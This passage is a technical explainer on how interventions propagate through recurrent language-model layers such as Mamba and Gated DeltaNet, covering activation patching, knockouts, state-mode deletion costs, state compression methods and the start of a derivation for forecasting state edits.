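The sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if removing the tokens did not change the prediction, and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both predictions. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the full text, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 given the shortened text, the result is 0.3.

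In a recurrent model, removing the tokens before t is the same as zeroing every layer's state and the convolution's short memory just before token t. Effective Remembrance therefore measures the effect that a very large ablation has T − t tokens later.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested released Mamba-2 models on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the length used in training. The measure rose sharply as soon as the earliest tokens were missing, although one would expect the first few thousand tokens to have little influence on the last prediction. Goomba Lab's *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, a blog post about the same work, describes the measure as approaching 1 when the model sees only the second half of the text.

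This isn't evidence of useful memory, because these models predict very badly beyond their training length. When t is above 6,144, the shortened text fits within that length, so the measure compares a failing run on the full text with a working run on the shortened text.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to states that never occurred in training. Each training sequence started from a zero state and ended after 2,048 tokens. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the spread of the state's values at token 8,192 was almost twice that at token 2,048, and a few heads (groups of channels with a shared decay) caused the increase.

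Their remedy, State Passing, is to continue training with the final state of an unrelated text as the starting state, except in a random 10% of cases, which start from zero. For Mamba-2, this took 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training. Afterwards, Effective Remembrance was low for distant tokens and rose gradually for more recent ones, and predictions stayed good far beyond the training length. Gated Linear Attention, a related recurrent design, was trained on texts of 512 tokens. After State Passing, tokens more than 512 positions back had little effect on it, but those almost exactly 512 back still had a very large effect.

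A 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 with State Passing also did better than the original on questions that depend on facts scattered through long texts, and its performance remained reasonable up to 256,000 tokens, so the further training did not simply make the model forget. A brief period of training can change whether an early disturbance persists or fades in the same architecture, which means a half-life measured in one version of a model may not apply to the next.

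Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tried starting from random noise, which shows how a model responds to unrealistic states. Noise with a fixed spread, used only in training, did not fix the 780-million or 1.3-billion-parameter models. Matching the noise to the mean and spread of each head's real states fixed the smaller model but not the larger one, presumably because the coordinates of the larger model's real states depend on one another. Starting from noise at test time made predictions for the first tokens considerably worse. Adding a random vector to a state may therefore do more damage than the vector's length suggests.

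### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

Some tasks require a model to carry an exact symbol forward, such as whether a switch that has been flipped many times is now on or off. In these tasks, small errors matter if they build up, and a layer's update rule determines whether it can remove them.

Consider any update of the form h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t in which A_t and b_t depend only on the layer's input. Such an update is called affine, and Mamba's is one. Let p and q be the states that stand for "on" and "off", and suppose an error has moved the state from p a small fraction ε of the way towards q. With the same input from then on, the b terms cancel, and after k tokens

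```
distance between on and off  =  A_k … A_1 (q − p)
error                        =  A_k … A_1 ε (q − p)
```

The same product of matrices multiplies the error and the distance between "on" and "off", so the error remains the fraction ε of that distance whatever the matrices are, even if both decay. A token that sets the switch to a known position can erase the error by erasing the old state, but a token that flips the switch can't, because the new position depends on the old one.

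A nonlinear unit can correct the error. Near either of the tanh unit's two stable points, each step without input multiplies an error by 0.39, while the points themselves stay 1.72 apart.

This lets us forecast when an affine layer will lose a symbol. Suppose a mode stores a bit as +1 or −1, later layers read its sign, and each token adds an error of 0.001. If the mode keeps all of its value and every error points towards the other symbol, the sign flips after 1,000 tokens. If the errors have random signs, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens and reaches a typical size of 1 after about a million tokens. If the mode keeps only 99% of its value per token, the random errors level off at about 0.007, but the layer fails much sooner because the bit itself shrinks to that size after about 490 tokens.

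An intervention along the line between p and q behaves like any other error. A Mamba layer can't undo even a slight push towards "off", so the push lasts as long as the layer keeps "on" and "off" distinct. The tanh unit would erase the same slight push within a few steps, but it would make a push past the midpoint permanent. Mamba's higher layers can round the value they read, but with the text fixed they can't write the rounded value back into the layer below. But if the model writes "on" or "off" into its own text, the lower layers receive a clean copy of the symbol at the next token.

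## Which routes through Mamba carry an effect to the output?

A change that lasts in a Mamba layer's state alters the model's answer only if it affects the layer's output at a later token and the layers above use that output. Researchers find these routes by intervening at one place after another and measuring the answer each time. A good forecast must reproduce their measurements, including those from the many places where an edit has almost no effect.

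### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma and colleagues made one of the first such maps in 2024, using the patching procedure with the Jordan and Pelé prompts. They patched the residual stream of the 64-layer Mamba-2.8b one activation at a time, at every layer and token position. They averaged the results over 400 facts from six relations, such as a country's capital or a person's occupation.

Up to about layer 46, patching had a strong effect at the subject's last token ("Jordan") and very little at the prompt's last token. Above layer 46 this reversed, and the indirect effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1. This late effect is partly trivial, because an activation there already contains most of the finished computation. The switch is more informative, because it means that information about the subject moves to the end of the prompt at around that depth.

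Sharma and colleagues tested whether this information travels through the convolution and the recurrent state. They restored the residual stream at the prompt's last token while holding the state-space output there at its value from the Pelé run. In layers 47 to 50, holding that output fixed removed much of the effect of the restoration. At the subject's last token, blocking the layer's whole output reduced the effect most in roughly the first 27 layers, followed by blocking the output gate and then the state-space output. Mamba had no component that worked only at the subject, as a transformer's feedforward blocks do.

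They also tested where a new fact could be inserted, using ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. The edit makes the model's representation of a subject, such as Emmanuel Macron, produce a different answer, such as president of England. A good edit must also still work when the prompt is rephrased, and must not change the model's answers about similar subjects. On 2,000 test facts, edits to any of a layer's three main projection matrices worked well over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix W_o worked best.

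The patching map partly predicted which edits would work. Edits to W_o and to the output gate's matrix W_g became less successful after about layer 43, close to where the subject's token stops affecting the output. But although patching the output gate had only weak effects, edits to W_g could still insert facts, if unreliably at some middle layers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested replacing everything Mamba computes between the subject's activation and the answer with one linear formula. For each relation, they averaged the Jacobian over five examples and tuned the formula's scale, rank and starting layer. The formula gave the right answer for more than half the facts in only 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 in a Pythia transformer of similar size. It did worst for relations with many possible answers, so a first-order forecast made from a few examples would be unreliable for those.

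### Names that enter the state one token late

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task that needs information from several places in the text. After "Ann, Bob and Carl went to the park. Carl and Ann gave a ball to", the model should name Bob. Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, gets about 96% of such prompts right.

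They patched the input of one layer at a time, using activations from a prompt with a changed name. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects, both in this test and when they set each layer's output to zero. They then tested whether layers matter because they move information between tokens or because they process each token in place. They first gave every layer's convolution activations from the changed prompt, so that no layer could carry the right names forward. Then they unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always chose layer 39 first, and every final set contained layers 39 and 15. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token in place.

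Inside layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward by one token. At the token after a name, patching the part of the convolution that takes input from the previous token changed the answer. In "Bob and", the name therefore enters the state at "and".

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then swapped names inside the model. For each name and position, they averaged 50 to 100 recordings of the signal entering layer 39's state-space computation. Subtracting the current name's average and adding another's changed the output to the intended name more than 95% of the time. They take this as evidence that layer 39 represents names linearly. It is weaker evidence for forecasts that hold the gates fixed, because the swap also changed the layer's gates. The result also shows only that the answer changed, not whether the size of the effect matched a prediction.

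The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt, but much less so between a name's first and second mention. The convolution covers too few earlier tokens to distinguish a first mention from a second, so the difference must come from an earlier layer.

Later work confirmed the one-token delay. *Towards Universality* (2024) examined a 24-layer Mamba on texts of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B again. It used path patching, which lets a patched value act only along chosen paths and holds the others at their recorded values. Patching layer 17's state lowered B's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 8.1 to 10.2. For the signal that enters this state, the position made all the difference:

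| Where the patch was made in layer 17 | Drop in B's logit |
|---|---|
| At the first A | 0 |
| At the first B | 0.01 at most |
| At the token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |

Patching the state caused about as large a drop when the two As were 128 tokens apart as when they were 8 apart. A mode that kept 99% of its value per token would have lost 70% of it over the extra 120 tokens, so the modes that carry B probably decay more slowly than that. At distances of 64 and 128, patching layer 12 also caused a drop of about 2 points. This was larger than the drop from patching layer 20, the second most important layer at short distances, so the route may depend somewhat on distance.

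Neither study explains the delay, but Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* how much Mamba can rely on its convolution. They trained small models on lists of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, so that "K 4 M 7 P 2 M" should produce 7. Corrupting the key in the list cut their largest Mamba's probability for the right answer from 90.3% to 4.9%. Restoring the second layer's input at the value alone left the probability at 5.4%, but restoring it at the final key alone brought it back to 90.3%, so the first layer had already brought the needed information to the final key. In a transformer, restoring the value's token was enough, because the transformer stores the pair there and looks it up in a later layer.

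Mambas trained without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, failed to learn this task. In a variant of the task where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba did learn without the convolution, and it used two layers as the transformer does. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the route. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) also reports that, in models based on state-space layers, one component summarises a stretch of text at a single token and a later component retrieves the summary.

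### Estimating every patch from gradients

Treating each link between layers as a separate edge, including links from the input and to the output, gives 1,225 edges in Mamba-370m. Counting each position of a 20-token prompt separately gives 24,500. Patching all of them for many prompts takes a long time, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients:

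```
estimated effect of edge i → j  =  (change in layer i's output) · (gradient at layer j's input)
```

The change is the difference between the layer's outputs on the original and changed prompts, and the gradient is of the score used to judge the answer. This method gives a first-order forecast of a patch's effect. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together.

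Because the estimate relies on a gradient, it can be inaccurate when a patch makes a large change and the score is nonlinear. Suppose the score is tanh(x) and a patch lowers x from 3 to 0. The true change is −0.995, but the estimate is −0.03 using the gradient at 3 and −3 using the gradient at 0. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points from 3 to 0 gives −1.10, which is much closer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this averaging, called integrated gradients, and recommend 5 to 10 points.

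The paper plots the estimates and the effects of real patching but gives no correlation or average error, so it's unclear how well the two agree on individual edges. The estimates did rank edges well enough to find a working circuit, made up of only the highest-ranked edges needed for 85% accuracy. A second pass with real patching removed more edges, most of which had been harming performance, and accuracy on new prompts was then 88%. This pass also split layers into their parts, though, so it isn't a clean test of the original estimates.

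Testing did support one group of low estimates. The method kept some links from layer 39 at tokens before the last one but gave them very low scores, and removing all of them lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to estimates of this kind. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the results of real patching, the standard for judging these estimates, depend on the prompts, the corruption, the size of the patched piece and the score. An estimate can therefore be right or wrong only for one such set of choices.

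### Cutting the link between two tokens

Patching an activation changes everything downstream of it. To test whether one token directly influences another, transformer researchers use attention knockout, which sets the attention from the later token to the earlier one to zero. The equivalent in Mamba is removing one entry of the hidden-attention matrix.

Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still use the blocked token. The convolution spans four tokens, so the next three convolved signals also carry part of the blocked token into the state. Removing those parts as well would require splitting the activation function's output among tokens, and Pitorro and Treviso also found that this has no exact solution.

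They therefore used a blunter intervention, replacing the token's signal before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Doing this in ten neighbouring layers at once blocked the route from that token to all later ones. Across 700 facts, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability most in two places: the very early layers, where the model has to combine the subject's tokens, and layers 43 to 48, where, judging by the earlier patching results, the subject's information moves to the end. Blocking the other tokens in early to middle layers lowered the probability by up to half.

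In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to removing single entries and argued that this works despite the convolution. They zeroed the entries linking chosen tokens to the last token in a window of nine neighbouring layers, and moved this window up through the model. They tested this on 672 facts that every model in the main comparison answered correctly.

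| Source of the blocked link to the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Probability falls in late-middle layers | Same | Same |
| Words stating the relation | Falls in late layers, then rises sharply near the top | Same | Falls most in early layers |
| The last token itself | Falls in late layers, then rises to nearly 1 at the top | No marked reliance | Little effect |
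| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Large fall |

The result for the subject agrees with the 2024 study. Endy and colleagues place the sensitive band at roughly 70% of the model's depth, and layers 43 to 48 lie between 67% and 75% of the way up Mamba-2.8b. The results for the relation seem to differ, with Sharma and colleagues finding an early effect and Endy and colleagues a late one. Both could be right, because the method Sharma and colleagues used also blocks information that first passes to tokens in between, while the one Endy and colleagues used blocks only direct links to the last token.

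In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's link to itself in the top layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however unsure the model had been before. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, cutting the link in the final layer alone was enough. This result was a surprise, and Endy and colleagues do not explain it. A forecast that treated every large entry in the matrix as support for the answer would have wrongly predicted a drop in probability.

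Because of the leak through the convolution, the absence of a large fall is weak evidence that a link doesn't matter, although a large fall is good evidence that it does. In *Towards Universality*, B entered the state only at the next token, so knocking out the entry for B's own token would probably have had no effect, even though the model was using B.

Endy and colleagues also introduced feature knockout, which blocks the same links for only some of a layer's channels. They ranked the channels by how slowly they decay under their learned weights, then compared the slowest third with the fastest. Blocking the slowest third between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest third did little. This was true of both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. For links from other tokens, blocking either third had similar effects.

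We can use this ranking of channels by their weights to predict which ones will carry information about the subject across a sentence. However, the ranking leaves out the step sizes, so a channel whose weights imply slow decay can still lose information quickly in some texts.

### What a knockout holds fixed

Removing an entry from the hidden-attention matrix takes away what an earlier token contributed to one output. The layer's gates, its state and its outputs at all other tokens stay the same. Changing the earlier token would also change the gates, so the two interventions measure different effects.

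Suppose a mode with entry −1 holds the value 1, and its write and read factors are both 1. The next token has a step size of 2, so the mode keeps only 14% of its old value. We can knock out this token's contribution, or replace the token with a filler that has a step size of 0.1 and writes nothing.

| What the token writes | Original output | After knockout | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
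| Input of 1 | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Input of 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the knockout has no effect because the token wrote nothing. But the token erased most of the memory, and replacing the token would raise the output by 0.77. A knockout cannot detect this kind of influence because it holds the decay fixed, and the decay includes the erasure.

The gates stay fixed only in the first layer of a knockout window, because the layers above recompute theirs. Sharma and colleagues' averaging method acts before the convolution, so the gates in the edited layer can change too.

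Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, separated a gate's influence from that of the content it controls. They studied channels and heads whose step sizes are unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. In Mamba-2, altering the input-dependent step size of these heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which corresponds to a fall of about 15% in the typical probability of the correct token. Suppressing the output of the same heads changed the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, and even 1.5 nats corresponds to a fall of 78%. The heads' effect on the loss therefore came mostly from something other than the gate activity that had drawn attention to them.

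Another set of heads, which shared just 13 of 254 with the first, had at least as large an effect when ablated. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise found no circuit in Mamba that was sufficient by itself.

This complicates the 2024 account of a single bottleneck, although the models and tasks differ. It also limits what we can predict from separate ablations. When Jiang and Zhang removed two groups of heads together from the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the loss at line breaks rose by more than the sum of the increases from removing each group alone.

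## Can the cost of deleting part of the state be computed in advance?

Jiang and Zhang had to run the model to find out how their two deletions interacted. For the modes inside one Mamba layer, one run of the unmodified model is enough to compute such interactions.

Bhattacharya published the method in July 2026. It applies to the original Mamba, whose matrix A is diagonal, so that modes never feed one another. Mode i of a channel contributes

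```
m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}
```

to the channel's output at token t, where g_t is the output gate. The output is the sum of these contributions plus a term that bypasses the state. Deleting a mode here means holding it at zero throughout the text. The layer's gates don't read its state, which is also why forecasts of state edits are exact, so a deletion removes the mode's own contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

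Squaring the removed sum at each token and adding up over the text gives

```
squared error of deleting a set S  =  sum of G_ij over all i and j in S
G_ij  =  Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}
```

The matrix G is a table of deletion costs. Its diagonal entries are the costs of deleting each mode alone, and the other entries are cross terms, which record how far two modes cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose two modes contribute 3 and −2.9 at a single token:

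```
            mode 1    mode 2
mode 1       9.00     −8.70
mode 2      −8.70      8.41
```

Deleting the first mode costs 9 and deleting the second costs 8.41. Deleting both costs 9 + 8.41 − 8.70 − 8.70 = 0.01, because their contributions almost cancel. If the second contribution were +2.9 instead of −2.9, deleting both would cost 34.81. The separate costs add up to 17.41 in either case, so we can't tell from them whether deleting both modes is harmless or damaging.

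For a channel with 16 modes, a table with 136 distinct entries is enough to give the cost of deleting any combination of modes. Filling in the table requires running the intact model on the text in question. A table made from earlier text helps with new text only if the modes behave the same way on both.

### How far the calculation reaches

Bhattacharya checked 4,464 configurations, covering every layer of five models, six passages of text and three settings for the number of modes kept. The calculated error and the error measured in the running layer differed by a median of about one part in a million and by at most 36 parts in a million. The standard code cannot mask single modes, so the masked layer had to use Bhattacharya's own decomposition. The test therefore mainly confirms that this decomposition reproduces the real layer, since the formula for G is an algebraic identity and needs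 no experiment.

The table covers each channel separately, but the layer multiplies the channels' outputs by W_o, which adds them together. Errors in different channels can therefore cancel or reinforce one another before reaching the residual stream. Predicting this would also require cross terms between channels.

One also cannot add up the tables for several layers, because a deletion in one layer changes the inputs and gates of the layers above. Engineers who compress models face the same problem with larger components. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier NVIDIA method that scored each block replacement in the intact model and assumed that the effects would add. The newer version compresses the model in stages, retrains it briefly after each stage and then recomputes the scores. Bercovich and colleagues also cut the state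 of all 40 Mamba layers from 128 to 96 modes. Because they trained the model further afterwards, its final accuracy is weak evidence of how much that deletion alone would have reduced it.

In Mamba-2, the calculation is exact only up to the normalisation step, which uses a shared divisor. The table would also need 8,256 entries per channel for 128 modes, so Bhattacharya computed the errors during the run instead of storing tables.

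### Different texts use different modes

Bhattacharya ran eight models on 1,024-token stretches of English prose, code and technical text, and calculated the error of keeping only half the modes in each channel. He chose which to keep in two ways. The fixed choice keeps the modes with the most energy (the diagonal entries of G) on average over one set of stretches, and applies that choice to other stretches. The same-text choice ranks the modes by their energy in the very stretch on which he then measures the error. He compares the two with a gap ratio:

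```
gap ratio = error with the same-text choice / error with the fixed choice
```

For example, suppose a channel has two modes but can keep only one. The modes had energies of 9 and 4 on the earlier texts, and have energies of 1 and 16 on the new text. The fixed choice keeps the first mode and deletes the second, which gives an error of √16 = 4. The same-text choice deletes the first mode instead, which gives an error of √1 = 1. The gap ratio is therefore 1/4 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the fixed choice was just as good.

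In the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed choice produced roughly twice the error. In the smaller Mamba-1 models, the affected layers were clustered between 60% and 75% of the way up the network, and the final layers had ratios close to 1. The affected layers also spread their energy over more modes, about five to eight per channel compared with two at either end of the network.

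Slow modes moved in and out of the top half most often. Bhattacharya scored each mode from 0, if it was always in or always out, to 1, if it was in and out equally often. Fast modes scored about 0.3 and the slowest tenth scored 0.78. A slow mode accumulates writes from many tokens, so its energy depends more on the preceding text.

The gap ratio somewhat exaggerates the change, because the same-text choice selects its modes on the same data used to evaluate it. Comparing the chosen sets directly shows a smaller change. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the sets for different types of text in the 130-million-parameter Mamba had a median distance of 0.29, while the sets for the two halves of a single stretch had a distance of 0.22. In a pilot, sets from different types of text were 1.28 times as far apart as sets from the same type, short of the factor of 1.5 that Bhattacharya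 had specified beforehand. However, the difference had the expected sign in all 368 layers.

### Freezing one signal at a time

The step size, the write map B_t and the read map C_t all vary with the text, and any of them could be changing which modes matter. Bhattacharya froze each in turn at its average value, recomputed the layer's contributions and measured the gap ratio again. Freezing one that is responsible should raise the ratio towards 1.

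| Frozen signal | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are medians, taken over the four most affected layers for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2. Freezing the write map removed most of the gap, while freezing the step size barely changed it. Rescaling the frozen layer's output to its original energy didn't change the result, so a weaker signal doesn't explain it.

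The equations make this plausible. B_t has a separate entry for each mode, so a token can write strongly into one mode and hardly at all into another. All the modes in a Mamba-1 channel share one step size, which scales their writes equally. The step size affects modes differently only through decay. For example, a step size of 3 keeps 5% of a mode whose entry in A is −1 and 74% of a mode whose entry is −0.1.

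Bhattacharya calls the write map "largely sufficient" for the changes in mode use, which seems too strong. The ratio was 0.96 with the write map frozen and 0.70 in the real layer. With only the write map free to vary, it was 0.87, about a third of the way from 0.96 to 0.70. The full effect seems to require the read map, and perhaps the step size, to vary as well.

The experiment concerns which modes a layer uses, and the step size can matter a great deal without changing which modes those are. If a token's step size made every contribution in a channel ten times larger, the output would change tenfold, but the ranking of the modes and the gap ratio would stay the same. When Gu and Dao trained models with different combinations of varying signals, letting the step size vary helped the most. Jiang and Zhang also set the whole step size to zero in the Mamba-1 channels that respond to the start-of-text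 marker, which stops those channels from writing anything. On predictions tied to that marker, this raised the loss by 2.93 nats more than doing the same to an equal number of random channels in the 130-million-parameter model, and by 1.74 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) comes closer to Bhattacharya's result with a different measure. It tests Mamba-130m on random sequences that appear twice in a row, so the model can predict the second copy only from the first. Fixing the step size at each position, regardless of the tokens, preserved part of the model's ability to predict the second copy. In an image model, freezing all three signals in a single Mamba block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points, but freezing them in every block at once lowered it by 0.79 points, even when each signal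 kept its average pattern over positions. Freezing one block at a time can therefore make these signals look less important than they are.

### Perplexity after deleting half the state

To see how deletions affect a whole model, Bhattacharya deleted half the modes in every layer and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

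| Model | Intact | Fixed choice by energy | Hankel-style ranking | Layer-adaptive ranking | Same-text choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1 790M | 8.05 | 8.78 | 9.29 | 12.23 | 7.75 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 12.30 | 13.58 | not run | not run | 11.00 |
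| Mamba-2 780M | 8.07 | 8.53 | not run | not run | 7.33 |

With the same-text choice, models with half their state deleted predicted better than intact ones. The choice comes from a first pass over the whole stretch, including the tokens that the model must then predict, so the selected modes can carry information about later tokens into earlier predictions. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first 512 tokens and scored only the rest, the advantage disappeared. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba, perplexity on the second half was 10.37 for the intact model, 12.19 with the fixed choice and 11.69 with the choice from the first half.

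Bhattacharya therefore presents the same-text figures as an upper bound on the gain from adapting the selection to the text, since a selector used during generation has no access to later text. His selector ranks modes by their separate energies and ignores the cross terms, so a better set of modes may exist and the bound isn't mathematically strict.

Realistic methods for choosing modes recovered little of the gain. Choosing modes based on the first half of a stretch of text recovered 18–26% of the gain on the second half. Using one fixed set of modes for each type of text recovered only 2–6%, even though the mode energies identify the type almost perfectly. The important modes change within a text over a few hundred tokens, so a table of deletion costs soon goes out of date.

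The effect of a deletion also depends on the task. With the fixed choice, the 790-million-parameter Mamba's accuracy fell from 63% to 41% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On two question sets that need little long-range memory, deleting half the state had almost no effect.

### Rankings fixed before the text arrives

For a layer with constant A, B and C, control theory can bound the output error caused by a deletion for every possible input. The method, balanced truncation, first changes the coordinates of the state. Each new coordinate has a Hankel singular value, which is large only if inputs drive that coordinate strongly and it strongly affects the output. The method then drops the coordinates with the smallest values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) states that the error's size relative to the input is at most twice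 the sum of the discarded values. If they sum to 0.01, the error is at most 2% of the input's size. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) uses these sums to decide how many coordinates each layer should keep.

The guarantee doesn't cover a selective layer, whose matrices change at every token. It also doesn't cover deleting a layer's original modes without changing coordinates first, which is what most pruning methods do. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, rank original modes in constant layers by their largest possible gain:

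```
gain of mode i  =  (size of C_i B_i) / (1 − |a_i|)
```

A slow mode with a keep factor of 0.99 and a write–read product of 0.02 has a gain of 2. It ranks above a fast mode with a keep factor of 0.5 and a product of 0.5, which has a gain of 1. Dividing each squared gain by a running total for its layer makes modes comparable across layers. In one family of models, deleting a third of the modes, chosen this way, reduced accuracy by 0.52% on average without retraining.

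The proof bounds the squared error of a joint deletion by the sum of the separate squared errors, which ignores the cross terms. This bound holds for contributions of 3 and −2.9 but fails for 3 and 2.9, where the joint squared error is 34.81 and the sum is 17.41. A safe bound would multiply the sum by the number of deleted modes. The layer-adaptive ranking does poorly in the perplexity table, but this isn't a fair test of the original method. The gain it relies on is undefined for a selective layer, so Bhattacharya had to use measured energies instead.

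*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses a ranking designed for Mamba-2. It runs the model on sample text and scores each mode by the average of its squared state times its squared read. It then deletes the lowest-scoring modes one layer at a time, updating later layers' inputs as it goes. This score is close to a diagonal entry of the deletion-cost table, again without the cross terms.

Their results suggest that weights alone poorly predict the effect of deleting part of the state. Across the 6,144 modes of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, modes with larger write and read weights did not tend to be more active. Using weights to choose which half of the modes to delete raised perplexity from 13.17 to 29.34, compared with 17.77 for random deletion and 14.23 for GHOST. A gradient-based ranking seemed to do slightly better than GHOST, at 13.94, but using it to delete 70% of the modes raised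 perplexity to 4,255.

Even the 13.94 is doubtful. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, got 539 when they repeated that test, and suspect the original run had deleted nothing. Bhattacharya found a similar fault in the released GHOST code, which leaves the model intact without warning on machines with certain fast kernels. After forcing the deletions, he measured perplexities of 13.98 for Mamba-2 130M and 8.77 for 780M on his own texts. Both were slightly worse than the results of his simpler method, a fixed choice by energy, and calibrating GHOST on his data barely changed them.

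### Deleting directions instead of modes

If two modes always hold equal values and the layer reads both, deleting either one changes the output. But one could replace them with their sum and difference, then delete the difference, which is always zero, without changing the output. In Mamba-1, this change of coordinates would complicate the recurrence, because modes with different decay rates would mix. In Mamba-2, all the modes in a head share one decay rate, so the change is exact.

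Shang and colleagues use this to adapt balanced truncation to Mamba-2. They record which state directions each layer writes to and reads from on sample text, then keep those that are both strongly written and strongly read. They keep more directions in layers whose Hankel values fall off slowly. Deleting half the state raised perplexity by an average of 0.3 across five model sizes, compared with 1.6 for GHOST. The method has no error guarantee, and it estimates the directions from only 4,096 tokens.

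They also found that the energy of the state is a poor guide to its content. In a typical head, one direction held 87–93% of the energy, but that direction mostly accumulated the layer's average write, much like a running mean. To test recall of specific content, they hid a five-digit number in a 512-token text. In the 130-million-parameter model, cutting layer 4 alone from 128 modes to 8 lowered recall by 67 percentage points. The same cut lowered recall by 45 points in layer 14 and 34 points in layer 10, and reduced it by no more than 5 points in any other layer.

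Perplexity barely reflects this kind of damage. Shang and colleagues kept a quarter of that model's total state and varied only how much of it went to the three sensitive layers. Increasing the allocation from 64 to 112 directions in each of these layers raised the model's recall of the numbers from 8% to 52%, but lowered perplexity only from 29.20 to 28.67.

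## Can the effect of writing into the state be forecast?

Besides deleting part of a layer's state, an experimenter can write something new into it and try to predict how the model's next-token probabilities will change. Young's *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, gives a short formula for predicting the change in Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version lists three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

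### A memory that overwrites itself

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed the layer to store associations between keys and values. The state of each head is a matrix S. At every token, the head computes a key k, a value v, a query q and two gates, α and β, that lie between 0 and 1:

```
S̄_t = α_t S_{t-1}                       decay everything
r_t = S̄_t k_t                           look up the value stored under the current key
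S_t = S̄_t + β_t (v_t − r_t) k_tᵀ        move that value towards the new one
o_t = S_t q_t                           read with the query
```

The layer scales each key to length 1. Suppose the value stored under a key is 10 and decays to 9. If the new value is 4 and β is 0.8, the stored value becomes 9 + 0.8 × (4 − 9) = 5. With β = 1, it would become 4. Values stored under keys at right angles to the current one decay but do not otherwise change.

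Like Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 decays its state and adds a key–value product, but it doesn't subtract the old value first. DeltaNet, an earlier design, subtracts the old value but has no decay. Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of all three and tested whether they could recall an item hidden in a long text. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet recalled it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. With 4,000 tokens of real essays, Gated DeltaNet reached 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet only 18.6%, because without decay it couldn't clear out irrelevant content.

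### How an added matrix changes over time

Suppose someone adds the rank-one matrix ε p wᵀ to the state just after token s. The vector w is the edit's address, which determines which queries will read it. The vector p is its content, and ε is its size. As in Mamba, a state edit leaves the layer's own gates alone while the text is fixed, and its keys and values too, so subtracting the unchanged run from the edited one gives:

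```
ΔS_t = ΔS_{t-1} α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)
```

Starting from ε p wᵀ, this gives

```
ΔS_t = ε p w_tᵀ
w_t  = α_t (w_{t-1} − β_t (w_{t-1} · k_t) k_t)        starting from w_s = w
```

The content p never changes. Each later token shrinks the address and removes part of its component along the current key. The change in what the head reads at token t is

```
Δo_t = ε p (w_t · q_t)
```

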